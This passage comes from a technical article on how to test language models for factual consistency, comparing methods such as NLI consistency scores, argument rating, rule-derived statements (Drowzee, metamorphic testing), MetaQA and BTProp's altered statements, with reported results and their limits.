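consistency = 1 − (1/*K*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ½ [*c*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ) + *c*(*b*ⱼ, *a*ᵢ)]

The NLI model compares every explanation in one group with every explanation in the other, in both orders. Consistency is one minus the average probability of contradiction.

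Assuming that the water claim is true, the language model might write that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude because the air pressure is lower. Assuming that the claim is false, it might object that the claim is correct, since air pressure falls with altitude. If the NLI model gives contradiction probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04 for these two explanations, consistency is 0.97. If the language model instead accepted the second assumption and wrote that water boils at 100 °C at every altitude, contradiction probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97 would give a consistency of 0.04.

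The score therefore depends partly on how readily the model follows instructions. A model that can correctly explain why water boils sooner on a mountain might still follow an instruction to assume that it doesn't, and it would get a low score for doing so. Maieutic prompting also elicits opposed explanations, but it uses them to generate further questions instead of counting them against the model.

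Vague explanations can also get a high score. Wang and colleagues say that an uncertain model, given the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, might write that people often mistake Sydney for the capital, and then that Canberra is the capital although Sydney is culturally significant. They expect this pair to lower consistency, but the two statements are compatible, so the formula should give them a high score.

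The method combines consistency with certainty, which is the absolute difference between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false". (If its two most likely next words both express the same verdict, certainty is 1.) Wang and colleagues tested the scores on three sets of claims:

- 187 claims from SciFact, which experts wrote from medical abstracts
- the part of FELM, a collection of labelled model answers, that requires world knowledge
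- 190 of the hardest claims in HoVER, each of which requires four steps of reasoning

They used five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Their main measure was expected calibration error, which they computed by grouping the verdicts by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its verdicts that were correct. The combined score had a lower error than the model's stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The error fell from 23.5% to 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, and from 39.4% to 20.8% for GPT-4o-mini on HoVER.

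Wang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of certainty and consistency, but by their figures, consistency contributes most. Consistency alone had the lowest error in nine of the 15 cases, the combined score in five and certainty in one. This is useful for testers who can't see a model's token probabilities, because consistency requires only the text of the explanations and an NLI model.

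A confidence score can have a low calibration error without distinguishing correct verdicts from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, giving every verdict a confidence of 0.7 produces no calibration error but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Wang and colleagues also compared how well the scores ranked correct verdicts above wrong ones. The combined score did better than stated confidence in most cases, but not for GPT-4o on SciFact.

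A tester can also use contradictory explanations to decide what to ask next. When the model was certain but inconsistent, Wang and colleagues took the two explanations that contradicted each other most and had the model write a web search query to settle the disagreement. Using this query instead of a longer, general one raised F1 (averaged over true and false claims) from 0.58 to 0.66 on SciFact and from 0.55 to 0.67 on FELM, but only from 0.55 to 0.57 on HoVER. A tester without web access could turn the disagreement into another question for the model.

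### Rating arguments for and against

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ask for one argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it, using a separate prompt for each. The model then rates from 0% to 100% how convincing each argument is. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it, and the arguments move it up or down. With one argument on each side, the rule for a starting value *v* is:

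- if the supporting argument has the higher rating: *v* + (1 − *v*) × the difference between the ratings
- otherwise: *v* − *v* × the difference between the ratings

In their example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument has a rating of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its final rating would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, which counts as true because it is above 0.5.

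Freedman and colleagues tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They made the claims from TruthfulQA, StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and medical exam questions. The table gives accuracy for two of the models they tested, with one argument for and one against each claim.

| Model and claims | Direct question | Arguments only | Arguments and the model's confidence in the claim |
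|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulQA | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyQA | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 74% | 83% |

The arguments alone did worse than a direct question in 21 of 22 comparisons across all models and datasets. BTProp also did worse than a direct question when it used only premises, even though it still counted the claim's own score. Evidently, a model can answer a question correctly and still write or rate the arguments badly.

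Freedman and colleagues value the method mainly because a person can see and dispute what led to the verdict. In one of their examples, the model rated a fallacious argument against a true claim at 0.9 and classified the claim as false. When a user lowered that rating to 0.5, the verdict changed to true. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system for this kind of reasoning.

Asking several models can produce better arguments. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small open-weight models each wrote up to three arguments about a claim, and GPT-4o mini rated the arguments. On the TruthfulQA claims, the arguments alone gave 71.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o mini by itself reached 80.2%. When GPT-4o mini rated the claim as well as the arguments, accuracy rose to 83.7%. Across all datasets and settings, rating the claim added an average of 13.3 points.

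On the medical claims, by contrast, GPT-4o mini did worse with the arguments, reaching at most 73.3%, compared with 76.0% alone. Ng and colleagues suspect that the small models had too little medical knowledge. If so, their arguments misled GPT-4o mini.

In these experiments, a second level of arguments changed little. It raised the score by 0.9 points when GPT-4o mini also rated the claim and lowered it by 1.2 points when it did not, while tripling the amount of text GPT-4o mini had to process. Jung and colleagues found a large gain from a second round, possibly because of their rule for discarding explanations. With only one round, they lose every explanation on which the model's answers conflict, but a second round may resolve the conflict. Ng and colleagues instead keep every argument and give the bad ones low ratings.

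In both of these studies, rating arguments usually worked better when the claim's own score counted too, so a tester who rates arguments should also ask the model about the claim directly. But maieutic prompting can work without that score, using the model's answers about the explanations instead. Jung and colleagues found that it judged 72.5% of the Com2Sense statements correctly, compared with 58.1% for a direct question to the same model.

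### Loose and sufficient reasons

A convincing reason can leave a claim unproven. The BTProp prompts include the claim that renewable energy sources will reduce global greenhouse gas emissions, with the supporting premise "Renewable energy sources produce electricity without emitting carbon dioxide." The premise is a good reason to expect lower emissions, but it does not entail them. New solar and wind farms could meet additional demand without replacing any coal plants. Emissions from farming, transport or heating could also rise by more than emissions from electricity fall.

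The other premise in that example is that more renewable energy reduces reliance on fossil fuels, the main source of industrial carbon dioxide. This rules out the case in which renewables replace nothing, but it does not establish what happens to all other emissions. A sufficient premise would be something like "Renewable energy will cut emissions by more than all other sources increase them". That is hardly easier to judge than the claim itself, a common problem with sufficient premises for broad predictions.

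The distinction affects what counts as an inconsistency. A sufficient premise can't be more probable than the claim, so a model that scores the premise at 0.95 and the claim at 0.6 is inconsistent. With a loose reason, the same two scores are reasonable. Someone can be almost sure that wind turbines emit no carbon dioxide while they run and still doubt that global emissions will fall.

Several loose reasons can be sufficient together, as the premises about air pressure and boiling are for the water claim. If *A* and *B* are two such premises, the scores should satisfy:

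*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*) − 1 ≤ *s*(claim)

Suppose the model scores the premises at 0.95 and 0.90. The chance that at least one is false is at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so both are true with a probability of at least 0.85. The claim, which follows from the two together, must be at least as probable. A model that scores the claim at 0.3 is therefore inconsistent, but this can't be detected from either premise alone. BTProp can't use such pairs because it compares each premise with the claim separately. A strict NLI model would label both premises neutral, while a more lenient one might fill in the missing fact and treat either premise as sufficient.

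Reasons against a claim differ in the same way. For the claim about carrots, the prompt includes the premise that the belief comes from Second World War propaganda. That explains why people believe the claim but doesn't make it false, since propaganda can be true. A better example is for the claim that introducing invasive species does not affect native biodiversity. One premise is that the zebra mussel caused large declines in native mussels in North American waterways. If that is true, the claim is false, because a single exception refutes a general statement.

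A tester can tell the two kinds apart by trying to describe a situation in which the premise is true and the claim is false. If that is easy, as it is with renewable energy, the reason is loose.

### Writing the prompt

A prompt asking for reasons for a claim could read: "Assume that the following claim is true. Give three facts that would explain why. Write each as a full sentence containing one fact, name everything you refer to, and do not repeat or reword the claim." The prompt for reasons against it would replace "true" with "false". The wording is new and untested, but each part addresses a problem in the methods above.

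The reasons for and against a claim should each get their own prompt, so that the model can't omit one side after judging the claim. Freedman and colleagues use separate prompts but let the model return "N/A" if it finds no valid and convincing argument. This prevents some absurd arguments, but it also means the model's initial judgement can influence whether it argues a side at all. Ng and colleagues leave the balance between supporting and attacking arguments to each model, which carries the same risk.

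Hou and colleagues require each premise, like the claim itself, to use full names so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It falls with altitude" is useless as a test statement unless "it" is replaced with "air pressure."

If a model rejects a premise that contains several facts, the tester can't tell which part it rejected. One of the examples in the BTProp prompts has this problem. The second premise against the carrot claim says in a single sentence that carrots are rich in vitamin A, that vitamin A is necessary for healthy vision, and that carrots do not improve night vision beyond normal levels.

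The last part of the same sentence is also little more than a denial of the claim. A restatement like this is not a reason, and its score mostly repeats the result of the direct question. The same is true of supporting premises such as "Studies confirm that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude", which adds only an unnamed authority. A tester can filter out many of these restatements by removing every premise that contains both the claim's subject and what the claim says about it.

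Finally, the model should judge each premise in a new conversation. If the premise is judged in the same conversation as the argument it was meant to support, the model may simply agree with what it has just written.

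## Deriving statements that must hold or must fail by rule

When a model writes its own reasons for a claim, the tester has to work out afterwards how each reason relates to the claim. A stricter alternative is to derive the test statement from the claim by a rule, so that the tester knows how the two are related before the model judges either. For example, reversing "France borders Spain" gives "Spain borders France", which must be true if the first statement is.

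Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output is hard to look up. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a metamorphic relation as a condition that must hold among the outputs for several related inputs if the program is correct. For example, a program that labels the mood of film reviews should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label, and if it doesn't, at least one label is wrong.

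### Questions that an answer implies

In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) presented an early version of this idea for question answering. They argued that a system that answers "red" to "What color is the rose?" should lose credit if it then answers "no" to "Is the rose red?"

They worked with two datasets: VQA, which has questions about photographs, and SQuAD, which has questions about paragraphs of text. Their program parses the grammar of a question and its answer, then rewrites them as a new question with a known answer. From "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom", it derives three:

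- "Is this a bathroom?" must get a "yes", because it is equivalent to the original answer.
- "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" must also get a "yes", as a consequence.
- "Is this a kitchen?" must get a "no", because it contradicts the original answer.

To check the rules, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people an original question and its answer without the photograph or paragraph. People answered 99% of the derived VQA questions and 95% of the derived SQuAD questions, and 97% of those answers were correct. They answered only 13% and 4%, respectively, of other questions about the same photographs and paragraphs, so the derived answers did follow from the original ones.

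The three VQA systems that Ribeiro and colleagues tested gave the implied answer 72.5% to 75.0% of the time. On contradicting questions, they were right only 42.3% to 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. They did worst when the question raised a number by one, such as "Are there 2 birds?" after the answer "1", with 22.4% to 35.3% right. The researchers suspect the cause is the training data, in which 12.3% of answers but only 0.3% of questions contained numbers.

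### Seven rules and where they fail

The table gives one example of each common rule, using the terms from the first section.

| Rule | Claim | Test statement | The test statement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The Berlin Wall fell in 1988. | The Berlin Wall did not fall in 1988. | the plain negation |
| Symmetry | France borders Spain. | Spain borders France. | an equivalence |
| Inverse | Tolstoy wrote *War and Peace*. | *War and Peace* was written by Tolstoy. | an equivalence |
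| Transitivity | Kyoto is in Kansai. | Kyoto is in Japan. | a consequence, since Kansai is in Japan |
| Category membership | The zebra mussel is a mollusc. | The zebra mussel is an animal. | a consequence, since all molluscs are animals |
| Conjunction | The Berlin Wall fell in 1988. | The Berlin Wall fell in 1988 and Germany reunified in 1990. | a strict supporting premise |
| Disjunction | The Berlin Wall fell in 1988. | The Berlin Wall fell in 1988 or 1989. | a consequence |

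Transitivity and category membership both rely on a second fact. A model that affirms "Kyoto is in Kansai" and denies "Kyoto is in Japan" might also place Kansai in another country, which would make its answers consistent. The tester therefore has to test "Kansai is in Japan" too, and can call the model inconsistent only if it affirms both facts and denies the conclusion.

All seven rules are valid in formal logic, but each can go wrong in ordinary sentences.

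"Not" can apply to a whole claim or to part of it. "All metals are not magnetic" can mean that no metal is magnetic or that some metals aren't, and only the second meaning is the plain negation of "All metals are magnetic". Starting the negation with "It is not true that" avoids the ambiguity. Negative questions can also sound leading. For example, "Is Kyoto not in Japan?" suggests that it is. For this reason, Li and colleagues began all their yes-or-no questions about labels with "Is it true that".

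Only some relations are symmetric. "Sibling" holds in both directions, but if Anna is Ben's sister, Ben isn't Anna's sister. The tester therefore needs a list of relations that are safe to reverse.

Inverse statements are usually safe to derive, but inverse questions may have many correct answers. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example based on a paragraph about Kublai Khan's family. The question "When did Zhenjin die?" has the answer 1285, and its inverse is "Who died in 1285?" The paragraph makes it clear that the answer is Zhenjin, but without it a model could correctly name anyone else who died that year. A tester without a source text should therefore ask whether Zhenjin died in 1285.

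Some relations are only almost transitive. People say that Istanbul is in Turkey and that Turkey is in Asia, but a large part of Istanbul is in Europe. "Near" is even less transitive. Each house on a long road is near the next one, but the first isn't near the last.

Category rules fail when a word has two senses. "Thermometers contain mercury" and "Mercury is a planet" would imply that thermometers contain a planet. A database can store the metal and the planet as separate entries, but the ambiguity returns when a program writes the entries out as sentences. Rules that drop adjectives can also fail. Ribeiro and colleagues' program correctly derived "Is this a home?" from "Is this a Christian home?", but the same rule would wrongly treat a toy gun as a gun and a former chancellor as a chancellor.

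"And" can join two things into a group, so if a table and a chair cost $100, neither has to cost $100 alone. "And" can also suggest an order of events, so "Germany reunified and the Berlin Wall fell" may seem false to a reader even though both parts are true.

"Or" often suggests that the speaker doesn't know which option is right, or that only one of them can be. Someone who knows the Wall fell in 1989 would not normally say it fell in 1988 or 1989, and a model that imitates human speech might reject the sentence as misleading. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues more generally that valid conclusions differ systematically from the conclusions people draw. A fact-checker that tests only for validity would therefore miss misleading claims.

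### Deriving new facts from a knowledge base

*Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of the same name that uses rules to generate test questions in bulk. The system starts from a knowledge base, a collection of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). The researchers collected 1,647,206 triples about 54,483 people, places and other things from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata.

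Drowzee then works in four steps:

1. A logic program applies negation, symmetry, inverse and transitivity to the triples, or chains several rules together, to derive new facts.
2. Templates turn each derived fact into a question with a known answer of yes or no.
3. The model answers the question and lists the facts it used.
4. Drowzee converts those facts into triples and compares them with the triples in the knowledge base. If they differ too much, it counts the response as a hallucination.

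In one test, Li, Li and colleagues asked Llama2-7B whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had served in the same war. Both served in the First World War, so the correct answer is yes. Llama2-7B answered yes, but with the explanation that Karbyshev was born in 1960 and was therefore alive during the Second World War. The researchers present this response as a typical hallucination, so Drowzee's hallucination rates include correct answers with false reasons.

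They put 7,200 questions in nine subject areas to six models that are now old. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate (24.7%), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had 42.1%, and the worst model had 59.8%. Questions from the transitive rule produced the most hallucinations. About half of all hallucinations were reasoning errors and about 40% involved false facts, with some overlap. These shares are rough because GPT-4 sorted the hallucinations, and it was right in only about 71% of the 100 cases that people checked.

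Two scoring choices affect the hallucination rates. Drowzee counts a refusal as correct, so a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. It also compares the relations in the response with those in the knowledge base, dividing the number they share by the number of distinct relations across both. It does the same for the people and things named, and counts the response as a hallucination if either result is below 0.8. A response that gave all three relevant relations and a correct fourth would therefore score 3/4 = 0.75 and fail. This may be rare in practice, since Li, Li and colleagues report that Drowzee correctly classified all 270 responses they checked.

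The rules guarantee that a derived fact is true only if the original triple is true. Li, Li and colleagues illustrate negation with a triple stating that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, from which they derive that "Murakami did not win" is false. The derivation follows the rule, but the triple is wrong because Murakami has never won the prize, as they note elsewhere in the paper.

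The question templates can also weaken the guarantee. One negates a fact with "It is impossible for", which is stronger than "not". Murakami did not win in 2016, for example, but it was not impossible for him to win. Another template, in a question about two diseases, replaces "share similar symptoms" with "have totally different symptoms", but diseases with a few symptoms in common might fit neither description.

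### Testing "not", "and" and "or"

Drowzee compares a model's response with the knowledge base. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, instead compare a model's verdict on a compound statement with its verdicts on the parts. For two statements *A* and *B*, their conditions are:

- The verdict on "not *A*" is the opposite of the verdict on *A*.
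- The verdict on "*A* and *B*" is "true" exactly when both separate verdicts are "true".
- The verdict on "*A* or *B*" is "true" exactly when at least one separate verdict is "true".

These conditions apply whether the model's verdicts on the separate statements are right or wrong. A model that accepts "France borders Spain" and "Kyoto is in France" must also accept "France borders Spain and Kyoto is in France". Ghosh and colleagues found that models often break the conditions, and that further training on such statements improved their consistency by 14% on average.

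Their version of negation changes the claim's object instead of adding "not", so "Kyoto is in Japan" could become "Kyoto is in France". This works if the tester already knows that one statement is true and the other false, but it would not work for a claim whose truth is unknown, because both statements can be false, as with two wrong years for the fall of the Berlin Wall. If the relation allows several objects, both can also be true, as with "France borders Spain" and "France borders Italy".

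Yes-or-no verdicts also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model gives confidence scores of 0.4 to 1988, 0.4 to 1989 and 0.2 to 1990 as the year the Wall fell. With a cut-off of 0.5, it should reject "The Wall fell in 1988", reject "The Wall fell in 1989" and accept "The Wall fell in 1988 or 1989", which has a probability of 0.8. The three verdicts break the third condition even though the scores are consistent.

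A tester who has confidence scores can use limits instead:

- *s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*) − 1 ≤ *s*(*A* and *B*) ≤ the smaller of *s*(*A*) and *s*(*B*)
- the larger of *s*(*A*) and *s*(*B*) ≤ *s*(*A* or *B*) ≤ *s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)

If *A* and *B* can't both be true, as with the two years, *s*(*A* or *B*) must equal *s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*). If two logically unrelated statements each score 0.6, "*A* and *B*" can score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, so a model could reasonably accept each statement but reject the combination.

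### Having the model apply the rule

Writing a program for every relation takes work, so Yang and colleagues have the model do the rewriting in MetaQA. The method has four steps:

1. The model gives a short answer to a question.
2. It writes several reworded copies of the answer, then several negated copies.
3. It judges each copy separately as "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
4. MetaQA counts the answers that don't fit. If the original answer is correct, the reworded copies should get "Yes" and the negated ones "No".

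The hallucination score is the share of copies that got the wrong reply, with each "Not sure" counting as half:

score = (reworded copies denied + negated copies affirmed + ½ × "Not sure" replies) / all copies

MetaQA flags the answer if the score is 0.5 or higher. Yang and colleagues found that more copies improved the results, but with diminishing gains, and they recommend using ten.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which asks the original question several times and checks whether the new answers support the first. SelfCheckGPT fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the model gave the popular but false answer of about 10%. Its repeated answers mostly agreed, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a score of only 0.2, where higher scores indicate a likelier error. But the model rejected reworded copies of the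 answer when asked to judge them, so MetaQA gave it 0.75.

The test used 1,582 questions, including all 817 from TruthfulQA. Yang and colleagues first updated the accepted answers to 238 of those. Another 610 questions came from HotpotQA, whose questions often require comparing several facts, and 155 came from FreshQA. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. The last column is calculated from the share of wrong answers.

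| Questions | Wrong answers | MetaQA: precision, recall | SelfCheckGPT: precision, recall | F1: MetaQA | F1: SelfCheckGPT | F1: flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 18% | 0.74, 0.46 | 0.62, 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| HotpotQA | 28% | 0.76, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| FreshQA | 17% | 0.60, 0.47 | 0.57, 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

MetaQA did better on every measure but still missed about half of the wrong answers. The results with GPT-3.5 are less clear. MetaQA's F1 on HotpotQA rose to 0.72, but GPT-3.5 got 55% of those questions wrong, so flagging every answer would have scored 0.71. MetaQA's precision of 0.71, compared with 0.55 for flagging every answer, is better evidence that it was useful there.

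In the main comparison, both methods used a cut-off of 0.5, which may suit MetaQA better than SelfCheckGPT. Across cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.7, MetaQA's F1 was between 16% and 80% higher than SelfCheckGPT's. MetaQA with GPT-4o used roughly 15 times as many tokens as the original answer, and SelfCheckGPT used roughly 18 times as many.

Yang and colleagues did not compare MetaQA with asking the model once whether its answer was true. The model does much the same task when it checks reworded copies of its answer, so some of MetaQA's gain over SelfCheckGPT may come from judging an answer instead of producing another one.

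MetaQA asks the model to write each copy with a given relation to the answer, but the model can get that relation wrong. In the brain example, the model wrote "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans" as a negation, although the statement restates the original answer. The model then correctly judged the statement false, and MetaQA counted that as evidence for the wrong answer. With ten copies, each such mistake changes the score by 0.1. The model also wrote, as a negation, that people use more than 10%. This contradicts the answer but isn't its negation, because both would be false if people used 5%.

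Even the prompt has this problem. One of its example negations of "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan" begins "Japan does not consider baseball", which is about opinion instead of popularity. A tester who lets the model rewrite claims therefore needs to check the results, for example with an NLI model. Using a fixed rule for a well-understood relation makes this check largely unnecessary.

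### The price of a guaranteed relation

Rules need facts in a regular form, but the facts don't have to be in a database. A tester who knows only that borders work in both directions can turn "France borders Spain" into "Spain borders France" and ask the model about both. Yang and colleagues object that an earlier version of Drowzee assumed the facts were already known, and a tester could indeed just look up a claim that is in a knowledge base.

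Grammar rules don't cover every claim either. Ribeiro and colleagues could derive questions for 67% of the VQA examples and about 73% of the SQuAD examples. When they asked people to write implied questions, some used comparisons or common sense, such as concluding that double-decker buses have two levels, but the rules produced no questions of this kind.

A model can also learn the patterns that the rules often produce without becoming much more consistent in general. After Ribeiro and colleagues added derived questions to the training data, the three VQA systems' consistency rose from 72–75% to 94–95% on new questions from the same rules, but only from 72–74% to 76–78% on questions written by people. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) similarly notes that methods for training models to be factual and consistent need large knowledge bases and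 that extending the benefit to unseen facts remains difficult.

Deriving statements by rule helps least with abstract claims. For the claim that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude, a tester can add "It is not true that" or reverse the comparison to "water boils at a higher temperature at lower altitude". Both versions test whether the model recognises the same claim in different words. Neither covers air pressure, which a free-form reason would include. A knowledge base is also unlikely to contain a triple that could be turned into "Eating a balanced diet improves overall health".

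Rules are most useful for claims about named people, places and works, but a guaranteed relation can still make a weak test. For example, the transitive rule derives "Kyoto is in Japan" from the false claim that Kyoto is in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. The derived statement is true, so it doesn't expose the mistake, as with the decade in which the Berlin Wall fell.

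## Changing the names, dates, numbers and places in a claim

An altered statement changes one detail of a claim and keeps the rest, as when "Kyoto is in Kanto" becomes "Kyoto is in Kansai". This can expose an error that "Kyoto is in Japan" can't, because "Kyoto is in Japan" leaves out the region, which is the detail that is wrong. Either the tester or the model under test supplies the new value. The model's answers give the tester different information in these two cases, even when the altered statements are identical.

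### Swapping in a wrong value

In blind alteration, the tester replaces one detail with a plausible value without knowing whether the original was right. For example, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" becomes "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987", and the model scores both.

The table gives scores for three imagined models, all of which accept the false claim.

| The Berlin Wall fell in | Model A | Model B | Model C |
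|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1988 (the claim) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1989 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Model A has learned the wrong year, and no swap will reveal the error. Model C accepts any year in the late 1980s, so the swap to 1987 is enough to show that it hasn't learned the date. Model B identifies the right year but tends to accept whatever statement it is given. Only the swap to 1989 reveals this tendency, because model B rejects 1987 just as model A does.

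A rejected swap is therefore weak evidence about a claim that may already be false. The model would reject 1987 as the year the Berlin Wall fell whether it strongly favored 1989, the correct year, or 1988, the year in the claim. Only a swap to 1989 would distinguish the two cases. A program that picks one year at random from the five on either side of 1988 has a one in ten chance of picking 1989. If it picks four different years, the chance that one of them is 1989 is four in ten.

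Blind alteration is still useful for finding models like C. If a model accepts several incompatible values, its acceptance of the original claim is very weak evidence that the claim is true.

### Letting the model supply the value

BTProp gets the new value from the model instead. Hou and colleagues call this statement correction. Their selection prompt describes altered statements as variations made by changing key details, which sounds like blind alteration, but BTProp then does the following:

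1. The model turns the claim into a question about its key detail, such as "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?"
2. The model answers the question five times without seeing the claim. BTProp sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to 0.7 so that the answers can differ.
3. For each answer, the model rereads the claim with the answer as background knowledge and rewrites whatever is wrong. If the claim is correct, or the answer doesn't settle the matter, the model should return the claim unchanged.

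Suppose the five answers are 1989, 1989, 1989, 1988 and "the late 1980s". The first three produce "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", which contradicts the claim. The fourth produces the claim itself, which BTProp treats as an equivalent statement and so counts as support.

The fifth answer, "the late 1980s", doesn't settle whether the year was 1988, so under the instructions the model may return the claim unchanged. BTProp would then count this copy as support too, although the model never named a year. A tester can avoid this by having the model write "not settled" in such cases and leaving those copies out.

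Statement correction is more informative than a blind swap because the model produces the new value without being given a suggested answer. It would expose model B, which should answer "1989" to an open question, but not model A, which would answer "1988" five times and so produce five copies that support the false claim. The gain from altered statements in the BTProp experiments came from statement correction, so it isn't evidence for blind alteration.

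Hou and colleagues found that not having the model score these copies greatly reduced the number of requests without hurting performance. (How much weight the copies get is a matter for the final calculation.)

### Asking the right question

The question in the first step determines which detail the test covers. One worked example in the BTProp prompts is the claim that an anonymous entity known as Satoshi Nakamoto created Bitcoin in 2009. Its question, "Who created Bitcoin in 2009?", tests only the name, because the year is already in the question. A tester who doubts both details needs a second question about the year.

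The question also mustn't contain the value under test. In the prompt for GPT-3.5, the iPhone example hides the release year but asks whether Apple first released the phone in 2007. A model that tends to agree could just say yes. The question in the prompt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is better because it asks when Apple released the iPhone.

The GPT-3.5 prompt also includes an instruction not to hide the grammatical subject. This works for "*War and Peace* was written by Leo Tolstoy", where the question would be about the author. But in "Leo Tolstoy wrote *War and Peace*", Tolstoy is the subject, so the question would be about what he wrote. "*Anna Karenina*" would then be a correct answer that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Rephrasing the claim before writing the question would solve this.

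A model may not supply the right term even when it is told which one is wrong. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in answers from a science forum on Reddit and marked the wrong term for models to correct. GPT-4o restored the original term in 28% of cases, and the best open-weight model did so in 24%. These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy because only exact matches were accepted, so a correct synonym counts as an error. Still, they suggest that on specialised subjects, a model trying to correct a claim may often replace a true detail with a false one, which would count against a true claim.

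### When two versions contradict each other

An altered statement contradicts the claim only if the changed detail can have just one correct value and the new value really differs from the original. Many details don't meet these conditions.

| Problem | Both versions can be true | Only one version can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | Ashish Vaswani / Noam Shazeer was an author of "Attention Is All You Need". | The first author listed on "Attention Is All You Need" is Ashish Vaswani / Noam Shazeer. |
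| Aliases | Mark Twain / Samuel Clemens wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. | Mark Twain / Herman Melville wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. |
| Places inside places | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris / France. | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris / Lyon. |
| Units | Mount Everest is 8,848 metres / 29,029 feet tall. | Mount Everest is 8,848 metres / 8,348 metres tall. |
| Rounding | Light travels at about 299,792 / 300,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum. | Light travels at about 299,792 / 250,000 kilometres per second in a vacuum. |
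| Lower limits | At least 10 / at least 11 people attended. | At least 10 / fewer than 10 people attended. |
| Changes over time | Boris Johnson / Liz Truss was British prime minister in 2022. | Boris Johnson / Liz Truss was British prime minister on 1 October 2022. |

Statement correction can run into these problems even when no one chooses a bad value. If the question is "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", another example from the BTProp prompts, the model might answer "France". The original claim implies the version rewritten with that answer, so an NLI model should not label the rewritten claim a contradiction. If the question is who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the model might give six of the eight names. The shorter list doesn't contradict the full one unless the sentence implies that it is complete.

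Wording such as "at least" needs particular care because the original claim and a version with a different number can often both be true. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, had a language model alter numbers to create training examples for a program that checks a text against its source. They prompted the model to change the meaning, but one example in the prompt turns "more than 10 years ago" into "more than 11 years ago", and both are true of an event 20 years ago. Another turns "at least one" into "at most one", but both are true if there is exactly one.

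These changes work better for testing whether a source supports a claim than for testing a model's consistency. A source that gives "more than 10 years" doesn't support "more than 11 years", so a program that checks for support should reject the altered claim. But a model answering from memory can accept both statements without being inconsistent. To contradict a lower limit, the tester has to go below it, as in another of their examples, which replaces "more than 10 years ago" with "within 10 years". A number with "about" is even harder to contradict because it has no fixed limits, so the new number has to fall outside any reasonable reading of the original.

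Claims about facts that change over time need a date. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models stick to correct answers after reading misleading text. They first had a model rewrite questions so that each had a fixed, undisputed answer. For example, "Who is the CEO?" became a question about who ran a named company in 2015. A year isn't always precise enough, since an office can change hands within it, as when Britain had three prime ministers in 2022.

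Whether an altered statement is false can also depend on which part was changed. In part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the subject of a true statement with a similar one and presented the result as a false alternative. In one case, they changed "Belfast is located in Waldo County, Maine" to "Burnham Junction is located in Waldo County, Maine". But a county contains many places, and Burnham is also a town in Waldo County. Changing the county instead would have produced a contradiction, because a town is in only one county.

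When a detail does have a single correct value, the tester can check all the altered copies together. If the claim and its *k* copies give different values, at most one of them can be true, so:

*s*(claim) + *s*(copy 1) + … + *s*(copy *k*) ≤ 1

In the BTProp example about Adiele Afigbo, GPT-3.5 gave scores of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88 to three different statements about when he died. These add up to 2.76, not counting the high score it gave the claim itself. GPT-3.5 clearly had no reliable information about the date, although any one of the scores alone would have looked like near certainty.

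### Changing a name

Another problem is that a slightly altered name may not refer to a different person or thing. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi prompt the model to change one or two letters in a name. Their examples include "Abraham Lincoln" to "Abrahem Lincoln", "Dee Smith" to "Dee Smyth" and "cricket" to "cracket".

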